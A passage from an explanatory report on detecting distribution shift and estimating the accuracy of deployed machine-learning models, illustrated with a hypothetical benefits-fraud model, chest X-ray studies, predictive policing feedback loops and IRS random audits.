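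The calculation becomes slow for large batches because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records. Two batches of 1,000 records together contain about 2 million pairs. The agency also has to choose a suitable k and rescale the data. Without rescaling, a £500 difference in income could outweigh the difference between a claimant who had moved house and one who had not.

### A classifier that separates old records from new

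Another way to compare whole records is to train a second model to guess which batch a record came from:

1. Take equally large batches of old and new records, and mark each record as old or new.
2. Train a classifier on half of each batch.
3. Test it on the other half.
4. If it guesses correctly significantly more than 50% of the time, the batches differ.

The agency first has to remove dates and case numbers, which would give the answer away.

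This method can also show what has changed, because someone can read the records that the classifier rates most likely to be new. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tried it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits split into a training set and a test set. The tests found a difference between the two sets, which researchers usually assume are alike. The digits that the classifier rated most likely to be new included many sixes, and the researchers found that the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right.

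### Testing the model's own outputs

An agency can also compare the scores that its model gives to old and new records. Rabanser and colleagues take this idea from earlier work by Lipton, Wang and Smola, who developed it to detect label shift. Suppose the claims model flags 60% of fraudulent claims and 3% of honest ones. When 4% of claims are fraudulent, it flags

0.60 × 4% + 0.03 × 96% ≈ 5.3%

of all claims. If fraud doubles to 8% and the claims otherwise look the same, it flags about 7.6%. The agency can see this increase without knowing which claims are fraudulent. The method fails if the model flags honest and fraudulent claims at the same rate, because the total would then stay the same whatever the level of fraud.

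The agency has to watch the scores, because its staff check the top 10,000 claims every year and the number investigated therefore stays the same even if the data change. Comparing the whole distribution of scores, for example with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, is safer than comparing only the average. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two changes among borrowers that push the predicted risk in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

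### How well do the tests detect a shift?

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs used in several poisoning experiments. They altered the new images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating pictures or removing examples of one class, and varied the strength of most changes and the share of images affected. The table gives the share of shifts that some of the methods detected:

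| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on the model's scores | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not tested |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not tested |
| Classifier for old and new images | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the model's scores worked best overall, even for shifts the method wasn't designed to detect. This is convenient for an agency, which already has the scores. The classifier did badly with few images but caught up as the number grew.

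Detection rates for different shifts varied widely around the average. With 100 images, the test on the model's scores detected 82% of the large shifts but only 14% of the small ones, and with 10,000 images it still detected only 54% of the small ones. When examples of one class went missing, a form of label shift, it detected the change only 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

These results come from artificial changes to images, so the percentages won't carry over to benefit claims. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that tests on compressed data are no defence against a determined attacker, who could change the inputs without changing the compressed version.

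### Why the index can be zero when the model fails

A detected shift may not make the model less accurate. In another experiment, Rabanser and colleagues used photographs of objects turned by 0 to 175 degrees as the old data, and photographs of the same objects turned by 180 to 355 degrees as the new data. The tests correctly found a difference, but the model classified the new photographs just as well.

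The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the mix of claims stays at 50%, 30% and 20%, but fraud moves from childcare to housing:

| Claim type | Claims a year, before and after | Fraudulent before | Fraudulent after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 100,000 | 2,000 (2%) | 6,000 (6%) |
| Disability | 60,000 | 1,800 (3%) | 1,800 (3%) |
| Childcare | 40,000 | 4,200 (10.5%) | 200 (0.5%) |

The stability index is zero because no share has changed. If the other fields also stay the same, no test on the inputs or the scores will detect a change, because the same model gives the same scores to the same claims. If the model still flags 10,000 childcare claims for investigation, investigators will find about 50 cases of fraud, down from about 1,050 before, and only labels can reveal this drop.

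In practice, the inputs would rarely stay exactly the same. If 4,000 fraudulent claimants switched from childcare to housing, the shares would become 52%, 30% and 18%, but the index would be only 0.003, far below the usual limits. A significance test on a month of claims would probably raise an alarm, but the agency might well dismiss it as another tiny change in a large batch.

The earlier figures for recent movers show the same weakness. The index is 0.20 for the data drift, 0.0006 for the label shift and zero for the concept drift, so it is highest for the only change that left every score correct.

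Du Pisanie and colleagues note that a lender's debt-collection model can also appear stable while inflation or higher interest rates reduce borrowers' ability to pay.

### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

Kore and colleagues tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays from Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The X-rays dated from 2016 to 2020 and covered the first wave of COVID-19. The researchers applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to a compressed version of the images, to the outputs of a model that predicted 14 conditions, and to both together.

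For the pandemic, researchers compared samples of 500 X-rays from different months. The combined test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The model's AUC, which measured how well it recognised the 14 conditions, stayed almost the same, so anyone tracking only AUC would have missed a change that was obvious to radiologists.

The researchers then created artificial shifts by adding more patients of one kind to a sample of 4,000. They varied the added patients' sex, age, hospital, and inpatient or intensive care status, and these patients made up between 5% and 50% of the sample. The AUC stayed fairly stable in most of these tests too. The drift tests reacted more strongly, but not equally to every group. The combined test detected the change when added patients aged 18 to 35 made up 5% of the sample, but added patients over 65 had to make up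 30%. Kore and colleagues couldn't explain the difference, and they warn that a test may be worse at detecting changes that affect some groups.

Sample size made a large difference. With 4,000 X-rays in each sample, the combined test detected an increase in male patients once extra men made up 40% of the new sample. If half of the patients were normally men, the share of men would have to rise from 50% to 70%. With 500 X-rays, the test never detected the increase. That number had been enough to detect the effect of COVID-19, presumably because the pandemic changed the images much more. The dataset contains about 4,000 X-rays per month, so even this large hospital system would need a month to collect one sample, and a small clinic would need much longer.

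The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners cite this study when they recommend continuously monitoring both performance and inputs in high-stakes uses such as healthcare. For other systems, they say the interval between checks should depend on the application.

The AUC may have stayed stable because the model still worked, or because the AUC didn't reflect a real problem. Kore and colleagues acknowledge that tracking performance can't reveal drift that leaves performance unchanged, but they give good reasons not to rely on one average. In two of their tests, average measures changed by less than 3%, while results for individual conditions changed more, though these were also noisier. A program had extracted the true diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and drift could affect the program's accuracy too. The AUC also covered only the 14 conditions the model was built to recognise,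 so it couldn't measure how the model handled a new disease.

### Does a drift alarm mean that the model is worse?

Badea and colleagues applied 30 distortions, such as blurring, rotation and changes in brightness, to chest X-rays and gave the distorted images to two public models. One test compared the models' activations, compressed to 64 numbers, and the other compared five of their outputs. Both used a form of MMD on samples of 200 images. The activation test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%.

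The researchers also changed the activations in six ways that couldn't affect a model's outputs. The activation test raised an alarm all six times, while the output test raised none. Those alarms were correct because the activations had changed, but the models' answers were no worse.

The researchers tried to predict how much harm each distortion would do, measured mainly by the increase in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true outcome. Three measures of change in the outputs predicted this increase better than the average harm from other kinds of distortion did, but the size of the change in activations did not. When harm was instead measured by the fall in AUC, a measure based on activations gave the best predictions.

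Neither the output test nor the activation test can simply replace the other. In a follow-up, the researchers shifted the outputs of two other models. The activation test missed all six shifts, while the output test caught the four larger ones, which had worsened the Brier score.

The distortions were artificial, and both original models fell short of the researchers' minimum quality standard. The researchers kept the models and disclosed the shortfall. The two later models met the follow-up's standard and showed the same separation between detectable and harmful changes, which makes the main finding more convincing.

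The study supports Kore and colleagues' conclusion that drift tests can detect changes that average accuracy misses, but it weakens the case for treating every such change as a danger. If only the claims model's input fields trigger an alarm, the agency has reason to look for a new kind of claimant or a pipeline fault. If the scores have shifted too, the agency has more reason to check the model's accuracy soon.

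## Can accuracy be estimated without the true answers?

An agency can estimate a model's accuracy without new labels only if it assumes something about what has changed. If the assumption is right, the agency may get an estimate within a few percentage points of the true accuracy months before the labels arrive. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate can look normal while the model fails, and the agency can't detect the mistake from the unlabelled data.

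### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose again that the claims model uses only whether the claimant has recently moved house, and that the share of movers rises from 20% to 25%. A housing scheme may have relocated some tenants, which is data drift. Or fraud may have become more common, which is label shift. More fraud would also raise the share of movers, because fraudulent claimants move more often than honest ones.

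| | Claims from recent movers | Fraud among movers | Fraud among the rest | Fraud overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At training | 20% | 10% | 2.5% | 4% |
| After data drift | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| After label shift | 25% | 40% | 13% | 20% |

The model rates claims from people who haven't moved as low risk. After data drift, 2.5% of those claims are fraudulent, but after label shift 13% are. The incoming claims and their scores are the same in both cases, so any formula based on them and the old labelled records gives the same estimate, which must be wrong in at least one case.

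The agency can estimate the model's accuracy if it can assume what kind of change has occurred. If only the mix of claimants has changed, it can reweight its old labelled records, counting each mover 1.25 times (25/20) and everyone else 0.94 times (75/80), and calculate the model's accuracy on the result. If only the fraud rate has changed, it instead counts each old fraud case 5 times (20/4) and each honest claim 0.83 times (80/96). *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that a calculation that is right for one of these changes is wrong for the other. In general, accuracy can be recovered only if the data and the assumptions together determine P(y | x), the chance of each true answer for a given input.

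Collecting more unlabelled claims doesn't help. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that may return several plausible answers instead of one. They construct two scenarios in which the inputs are identical but the true answers differ, and prove that a method without new labels can be reliable in both only if it returns needlessly many answers in one of them. For the benefits agency, that would mean marking a lot of claims "fraudulent or honest", which is always correct but doesn't help an investigator. Han and colleagues stress that their proof applies when the change is unrestricted, and that methods with a justified assumption about the change can still work.

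### Average confidence

Most classifiers give a probability for each possible answer, and the model's confidence is the probability of the answer it chooses. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on new records. If three claims have confidences of 95%, 85% and 60%, the estimate is 80%.

Accuracy can be estimated from a model's confidence if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. An agency can check and correct the calibration on old labelled records, but it has to assume that the correction still holds for new ones. Garg and colleagues note that the correction seldom holds for neural networks.

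A US Air Force test from 2021 shows that a program's confidence can be much higher than its accuracy. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition program that first received data from a sensor viewing one missile at a slant. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson said that the program was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence indicated 90% accuracy.

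The 90% in the headline, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) reprinted, was the program's own confidence, not a reported measurement of accuracy. The article gives no accuracy figure for the original view and says only that the program performed well in perfect conditions. If Simpson meant average confidence, then as an estimate of accuracy it was about 65 percentage points too high, and an alarm triggered by falling confidence would probably not have gone off.

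These are an official's spoken remarks about an old experimental program, with no sample size or published evaluation. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so it isn't clear which caused the failure. But Simpson's explanation, that the program had the wrong training data, applies to other models too. A model learns its confidence from the same examples as its answers, so it can't learn how uncertain to be about one angle from examples of another. A test on the inputs would probably have detected the new view immediately.

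*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) also found that confidence-based methods underestimated how often radar detectors were wrong after conditions changed. The paper's alternative, which compares the detector's outputs with how common each label was in training, gave better estimates, but it can miss errors that leave the totals unchanged. If the claims model wrongly cleared 500 fraudulent claims and wrongly flagged 500 honest ones, the number of flagged claims would look right.

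### Thresholded confidence and disagreement

Garg and colleagues propose a method that needs only a cut-off, so the confidence values don't have to be accurate in themselves:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on old labelled records that it didn't train on. Suppose it is right on 850 of 1,000.
2. Find the confidence level that 850 of those records exceed.
3. Count how many new records exceed the same level. If 780 of 1,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 78%.

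The estimate is accurate only if the share of records above the cut-off continues to match the share of correct answers. Garg and colleagues prove that it does in a simple artificial case where the model relies partly on a misleading clue and the clue's reliability changes. They also show that the method overestimates accuracy if the genuine evidence in the records becomes weaker.

Another method trains two models on the same data from different random starting points. The share of new records on which they disagree is the estimated error rate. This fails when the models make the same mistakes. Two models trained on the accomplice's fifty false labels could both rate the gang's claims as honest, so their agreement would not be evidence that the claims are honest.

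Garg and colleagues compared these estimates with the true accuracy on images and text. The table gives the average error in percentage points, after they had corrected the models' calibration on old data:

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial distortions | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
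| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Thresholded confidence did best in all four rows, but its error nearly tripled on new subtypes of a familiar class, as when a model that learned "bear" from brown bears is given polar bears. On a similar collection of non-living things, the error was 18 points. A benefits agency faces the same problem when a new kind of claimant appears. An estimate with an error of 11 to 18 points can't reliably detect a five-point fall in accuracy.

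Accuracy is also the wrong measure for fraud detection. If 4% of claims are fraudulent, a model that labels every claim honest is 96% accurate. The agency needs to know what share of the fraud the model catches and what share of its flags are correct, and these are harder to estimate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that in one test on distorted CIFAR-10 photographs, thresholded confidence estimated these two measures with an average error of about 17 points. A version that treats each class separately reduced the error to 8.5 points.

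### D3M: an alarm for harmful changes

Sometimes an agency only needs to know whether its model has got worse. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, an alarm meant to go off only when changes in the inputs make the model perform worse.

D3M also relies on disagreement, but it doesn't train thousands of separate models. It gives a neural network a final layer that produces a range of plausible outputs for each record. The model's normal answer comes from the average of that range, and random draws from it serve as slightly different models. For a batch of m records, D3M calculates

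φ = the largest value, over all draws k, of (number of records where draw k differs from the normal answer) / m

The developer sets up the alarm with unlabelled records from a normal period that the model didn't train on:

1. Pick m records at random and calculate φ. Nguyen and colleagues used 5,000 draws.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times to find out how high φ usually gets.
3. After deployment, calculate φ for each new batch of m records.
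4. Raise an alarm if it reaches a level that only 5% of the normal values exceed. The developer can choose a different percentage.

If models that fit the old data about equally well give different answers for new claims, the old data don't determine which answers are right, and the deployed model may be wrong. The monitoring itself needs neither labels nor the training file, which is useful when the file contains personal data.

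Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of D3M that searches every model of a given type that fits the training data well. The real program only samples from such models. The proofs cover classifiers with two possible answers, and they assume that the correct answer for any given input has not changed, which rules out concept drift. Under these conditions:

- When a shift does no harm, the false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level if there are enough training records.
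- When a harmful shift raises the maximum disagreement, the alarm is very likely to go off if the batch is large enough. The necessary batch is smaller if the harm is greater or the original model was more accurate.
- When a harmful shift doesn't raise the maximum disagreement, the alarm is unlikely to go off, however many records the agency collects. This is more likely to happen if the original model was poor.

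The researchers tested D3M on three datasets where accuracy was known to fall. A heart-disease model learned from patients in Cleveland and Hungary and then met patients from Switzerland and a US veterans' hospital in Long Beach. An image model trained on CIFAR-10 received a newly collected set of similar photographs, called CIFAR-10.1. A cancer model received tissue slides from a hospital that was not in its training data. D3M detected the following shares of the changed batches:

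| New data | 10 records | 50 records | 200 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease patients | 38% | 69% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 40% | 74% | 99% |
| Tissue slides | 89% | 99% | 100% |

With 50 records, a test that compared the models' outputs had detection rates of 46%, 12% and 87% on the three datasets. This test was like the one that did best in the experiments by Rabanser and colleagues. Detectron, an older disagreement method, detected 82%, 83% and 96%, so it beat D3M on two of the three. But Detectron needs the training data throughout deployment and has to fine-tune models for each check.

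The figures for D3M are probably optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly based on how well it detected these same shifts, which an agency can't do for a change that hasn't happened yet. They also counted only runs in which the false-alarm rate on normal data was below 10%. An agency could apply that check before deployment, and would need to, because results varied widely. For the heart-disease patients, the detection rate with 50 records had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs.

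To measure false alarms, the researchers used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals and a model that predicted death within 14 days. They trained the model on records from before 2018 and applied it to each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly fell, even though the period included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the other methods. The researchers also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85. Performance fell clearly and all the methods raised alarms, so D3M's advantage on these records was that it raised fewer alarms over harmless changes.

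The benefits agency receives 200 claims in less than a day, so batch size would not be a problem. But D3M needs a neural network with the special final layer, which rules out many existing government models, such as those built from decision trees. An alarm also doesn't show how accurate the model is or what went wrong.

### Counterfactual model testing

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, try to answer both questions by separating changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline. They illustrate the need for this with a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel. When a database query fails, the pipeline records zero activity for active customers, much as failed queries in Allegheny County returned zeros for families with a history.

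The researchers simulated this fault for half the customers and estimated the model's F1 score by reweighting old records. The estimate was off by 0.16 because reweighting treats the false zeros as real inactivity. Assuming no change gave a smaller error of 0.09. When customers really had become less active, reweighting was off by only 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. Both the fault and the real decline lowered recorded activity, so it was impossible to tell from the activity figures alone which method to use.

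Leest and colleagues get the missing information from the pipeline's own records, such as whether a query succeeded, how old a stored figure is, or which version of a conversion program ran. Suppose an upstream office has switched the distance field from miles to kilometres. The benefits agency would proceed as follows:

1. Compare the pipeline's records from the baseline period with current ones, and find the changed conversion.
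2. Apply the same fault to old labelled claims by converting their distances to kilometres.
3. Reweight those claims to match the current mix of claimants, using only fields that the fault didn't affect.
4. Run the model on the altered claims and compare its answers with the known labels. This gives an estimate of current performance.
5. Restore the correct distances, keep everything else the same, and run the model again. The improvement is the estimated gain from repairing the fault.

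With several faults at once, the agency can repeat step 5 for each and start with the repair that would help most.

The researchers tested the method on twelve public datasets and three prediction tasks with changes over time, and added simulated faults. When the fault was missing data, the average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Data | Assuming no change | Reweighting alone | Reproducing both changes |
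|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve public datasets | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Streaming cancellations | 13.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

For the loans' F1 score under the same faults, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate than the method did. The faults were simulated, and the main tests assumed that the agency had correctly identified each one. When Leest and colleagues introduced four faults together and left some unidentified, the estimates became less accurate but were still useful.

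A twelve-week simulation of the streaming service tested the method with five faults and labels that took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, the method correctly ranked a fault in the payment data as the most damaging. A more obvious fault was causing a large share of queries for customer profiles to fail, but fixing it would have gained little. In week 9, the method correctly identified an error in currency units as the most important one to fix, although it underestimated the gain. The same test without reweighting suggested that this repair would make the model slightly worse.

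The method missed the sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The fall was in the original data, before the researchers added any faults, and they couldn't establish its cause. Reweighting assumes that customers with the same records still behave as they did before, so a change in behaviour that the records don't show could have caused the miss.

### When an estimate should prompt a check

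The benefits agency waits about six months for a typical label, so even a rough estimate of accuracy can be useful in the meantime. If estimated accuracy falls well outside its normal range, or D3M raises an alarm, the agency should investigate a sample of recent claims immediately rather than wait for the usual results. This is especially urgent if methods with different assumptions agree that accuracy has fallen, or if a known pipeline fault explains the fall. A false alarm takes up some investigators' time, but that is usually less harmful than six months of wrong scores.

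A steady estimate is much weaker evidence. If fraud moves from childcare to housing claims while the inputs stay the same, average confidence, thresholded confidence and disagreement do not change. These measures can also fail to detect targeted poisoning, because a model that has learned to clear the gang's claims may do so with high confidence.

The old labels come mostly from claims that investigators chose to check, so estimates based on them may also be more accurate for suspicious claims than for ordinary ones. Reweighting can't correct this if the investigators chose claims using information that isn't in the records.

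An agency should therefore use an accuracy estimate only to move a check earlier, never to cancel one. The check needs true outcomes for some recent claims, including claims the model rated as low risk. However, the agency may be able to combine a few of these outcomes with the model's predictions for the other claims.

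## How should true outcomes be sampled to check a model?

An agency should randomly select some of the cases it checks, including cases the model rated as low risk. Outcomes from flagged cases show how often the flags are right, but not how many cases the model misses. Random checks are expensive and most find nothing wrong, so the agency has to work out how many it needs and how to test the results repeatedly without frequent false alarms.

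### How a steady hit rate can hide a failing model

Suppose that a tax authority receives 100,000 returns and its model sends 1,000 of them to audit. The auditors find errors in 600, a hit rate of 60%. Nobody audits the other 99,000, so the authority has selective labels, and the share of all errors that the model finds depends on a number the authority doesn't know:

| | Errors found | Error rate in the other 99,000 | Errors missed | Share of all errors found |
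|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 600 | 2% | 1,980 | 23% |
| Second year | 600 | 4% | 3,960 | 13% |

In the second year, a new kind of error might spread that the model doesn't detect. The number of missed errors could then double while the hit rate stays at 60%.

Random audits would expose the change. If the authority also audited 1,000 of the other returns, chosen at random, it would expect to find about 20 errors in the first year and 40 in the second. Each of those returns had a 1 in 99 chance of selection, so each error found represents 99, and 20 × 99 gives the first year's 1,980 missed errors. This method, called Horvitz-Thompson estimation, divides each result by its case's probability of selection. It requires the authority to record those probabilities, and it can't correct for returns that had no chance of selection.

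The count also varies by chance. With 1,000 random audits a year, the authority would have a 95% chance of finding roughly 11 to 29 errors in the first year and roughly 28 to 52 in the second, so it would usually notice the doubling. With only 100, it would expect two errors and then four, and that difference could easily be due to chance. But 1,000 random audits double the workload, and at least 950 or so of them will trouble a taxpayer who did nothing wrong.

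### When a model's decisions shape its next training data

Selective labels do more damage when an agency retrains the model on them. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this in software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Their simplest version has one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn of coloured balls, red for neighbourhood A and black for neighbourhood B:

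1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the matching neighbourhood, and put the ball back.
2. If the officer discovers a crime there, add another ball of the same colour.
3. Repeat the next day.

Suppose that the officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should be proportional to the crime rates, so about 52% of them should go to B. They prove that the share going to B instead approaches 100%, because extra patrols in B produce extra records of crime there, and those records attract more patrols. If the two rates are equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting records, rather than reliably settling at 50%.

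Crimes that residents report themselves don't depend on where the officer goes. Adding them to the data weakens the loop but doesn't remove it.

The researchers correct for this by discarding some records of discovered crimes. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police drop 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B. Neighbourhoods with equal crime rates then add equal numbers of records to the data. This has the same effect as weighting each discovery by the inverse of the patrol rate, as in the tax example.

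Ensign and colleagues tried this in simulations based on drug-crime data from Oakland, California. Of the patrols split between the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the first area should have received 56.7%. When the models used only discovered crimes, the ordinary urn model moved to 100%, while the corrected one appeared to settle at the right share. The researchers also filtered the data going into PredPol, a commercial policing system, without changing the program. Its predictions were still noisy, but they now fluctuated around the correct ratio, which they had not done before. These results assume that discovered and reported crimes follow the true crime rates. The researchers call that assumption crucial and say the remedy might not work without it.

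The urn model counts crimes without counting visits. A fraud model trained on the share of investigated claims that proved fraudulent avoids this mistake, but it still has no data on claims that nobody investigated. If the benefits agency investigates only childcare claims, retraining or reweighting the model will not show that fraud has moved to housing claims.

### Random audits at the IRS

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits randomly selected tax returns through its National Research Program. It uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to build models that select returns for ordinary enforcement audits.

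*National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes how the IRS selects the returns. For tax year 2019, the IRS divided returns into 88 groups by income and other characteristics. It calculated a selection rate for each group by dividing the number of audits it wanted by the number of returns it expected. In one group, it wanted 1,118 audits from about 72.7 million returns, so each return had a 1 in 65,005 chance of selection. In another, with far fewer returns, the chance was 1 in 202. A program then gave every return a random number between 0 and 1 and selected those with numbers no higher than their group's rate.

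The numbers come from a seed, a starting value that makes the program produce the same sequence every time. Anyone with the seed can rerun the selection and check it. After a news report questioned whether the audits for 2017 and 2019 were random, a contractor reran the selection for the early months of each year's sample, and the new lists matched the originals.

The IRS later drew a smaller sample of 4,000 from each year's list because it didn't have enough staff to audit all of the more than 10,900 returns selected. However, officials didn't record the new seeds before they started, so somebody could in principle have tried one seed after another until a particular taxpayer stayed on the list. TIGTA found no misconduct, but the accomplice in the benefits agency could use the same gap to keep the gang's claims off the list. The agency should have someone outside the fraud team choose the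 seed and record it before the claims arrive.

The programme has also shrunk. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, reports a sample of about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001, 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2017. Such cuts affect small groups most. The programme used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, but the redesigned sample has included fewer than 500.

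Random audits are also slow. The IRS published its estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022. Auditors' findings can also be wrong. To allow for what its examiners miss, the IRS raises its estimate of the tax lost when individuals underreport what they owe from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. In a pilot, two teams of examiners looked at the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million and generally identified different problems. Random audits won't reveal a model's errors if examiners miss the same problems as the model.

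Random checks burden the people selected. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2025 Purple Book* (2024) describes complaints at a 1995 congressional hearing that taxpayers audited under an earlier random-audit programme were carrying the burden of a research project. Proposals included compensating them and waiving any tax, interest and penalties the audits uncovered. An agency that offered something similar might meet less resistance to random checks, but it would let some offenders off.

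Staff shortages make the choice between enforcement and measurement harder. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025* reports that new audits of individual returns fell 30% that year, after large staff losses.

The IRS now uses AI models to choose its research sample. For 2021, it drew 1,500 returns at random from groups that the models had helped to define, so every return still had a chance of selection. It chose another 2,500 because an audit seemed likely to change the tax bill a lot. The 1,500 returns can serve as a random sample, but the other 2,500 have much the same problem as any list of flagged cases. In May 2025, IRS officials told GAO that they had paused work on a process for validating these models because of competing priorities.

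### Can the same audits find errors and measure them?

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether the IRS could use one set of audits for both purposes. The team, which included IRS staff, had the results of the programme's random audits from 2006 to 2014. With every outcome known, they could treat the audited returns as a complete population and see what each selection method would have found and missed.

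Each method chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. It learned the results only after a year's delay, as would usually happen in practice. The researchers repeated the simulation on 20 random subsets of the data. Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, works like this:

1. A model predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find.
2. A program sorts the returns into groups with similar predictions.
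3. It gives groups with higher predictions a greater chance of selection, but leaves every group some chance.
4. It draws a group according to those chances, then draws a return at random from within it.
5. After the audits, it weights each result by the inverse of that return's chance of selection.

The table compares some of the methods. Bias is how far the estimate of the average tax adjustment was from the truth, averaged over the runs, and spread is the standard deviation of that estimate between runs.

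| Method | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Auditing entirely at random would have found about 70% less tax than the best method. Adaptive bin sampling found about 7% less, a difference that could be due to chance. Its estimates were almost unbiased, but they varied so much that a single year's figure could easily be off by 25%.

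Choosing only the highest predictions gave steadier estimates, but they were consistently wrong. Henderson and colleagues consider a method unacceptable for many public uses if it can't guarantee unbiased estimates. Their argument is strong when the estimate is an official statistic. An agency that only wants to notice a change might prefer a steady bias to a spread of 24.5%, but the bias may also change when taxpayers' behaviour does.

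The method that always chose the highest predictions found the most tax, so the feedback loop in the policing model didn't ruin the selection of audits here. The researchers suggest that the model's errors and changes in the returns varied the selection anyway, but they warn that this variety may not be enough in a larger population. They tested the method on a sample that the IRS had already selected at random, whereas in practice the IRS chooses from many millions of returns.

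### How many cases are enough?

For a simple random sample, the usual formula for the number of labelled cases is

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

where p is the accuracy the agency expects, e is the margin of error it will accept, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within 3 percentage points, it needs

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384

Halving the margin to 1.5 points takes four times as many cases, about 1,540. Population size hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of the population, so a small office needs nearly as many labels as a national one. An agency that wants separate figures for housing, disability and childcare claims needs a sample of this size for each.

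Henderson and colleagues note that in 2018 the US Office of Management and Budget asked for the same 3-point margin, at 95% confidence, in estimates of the percentage of government payments that are improper. Later guidance gave agencies more discretion.

A sample of 384 claims is too small to estimate what share of fraud the model catches. If 4% of claims are fraudulent, the sample will contain only about 15 fraudulent ones. If the model catches about 60% of fraud and the benefits agency wants to know that share to within 10 percentage points, the formula gives a sample of 92 fraudulent claims. Finding that many at random would take about 2,300 investigations, nearly a quarter of the 10,000 the agency can carry out in a year.

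The agency can reduce this number because it already investigates the highest-scoring claims and needs random checks only among the remaining 190,000. It can also check a larger share of the claims with middling scores, where missed fraud is probably more common, but it must then record each claim's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

### Why a test every week causes false alarms

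These sample sizes are for a single check. If an agency tests every week at the 5% level and nothing is wrong, each test has a 95% chance of staying quiet. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

Tests that add new cases to the old ones aren't independent, so the figure for them is lower, but the problem remains. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a steady stream of results and recalculated an ordinary 90% confidence bound as the data came in. At any one sample size, the bound was wrong in 10% of simulations, as it should have been, but the share in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose above 10%.

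The agency could divide the 5% among the 52 tests and run each at about 0.1%. That controls false alarms for the year, but it makes every test less sensitive, and the agency must decide in advance how many tests to run. Sequential methods largely avoid both problems. They produce a confidence bound that is valid at every check at once, so staff can look at the results whenever they like.

### Tracking a model's error rate

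Podkopaev and Ramdas use such bounds to monitor a model's risk, which is its average loss. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the error rate. The procedure is:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, and the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm, δ.
2. Use labelled baseline cases to calculate an upper bound, U, on the model's normal error rate.
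3. As new labels arrive, calculate a lower bound, L, on the average error rate since deployment.
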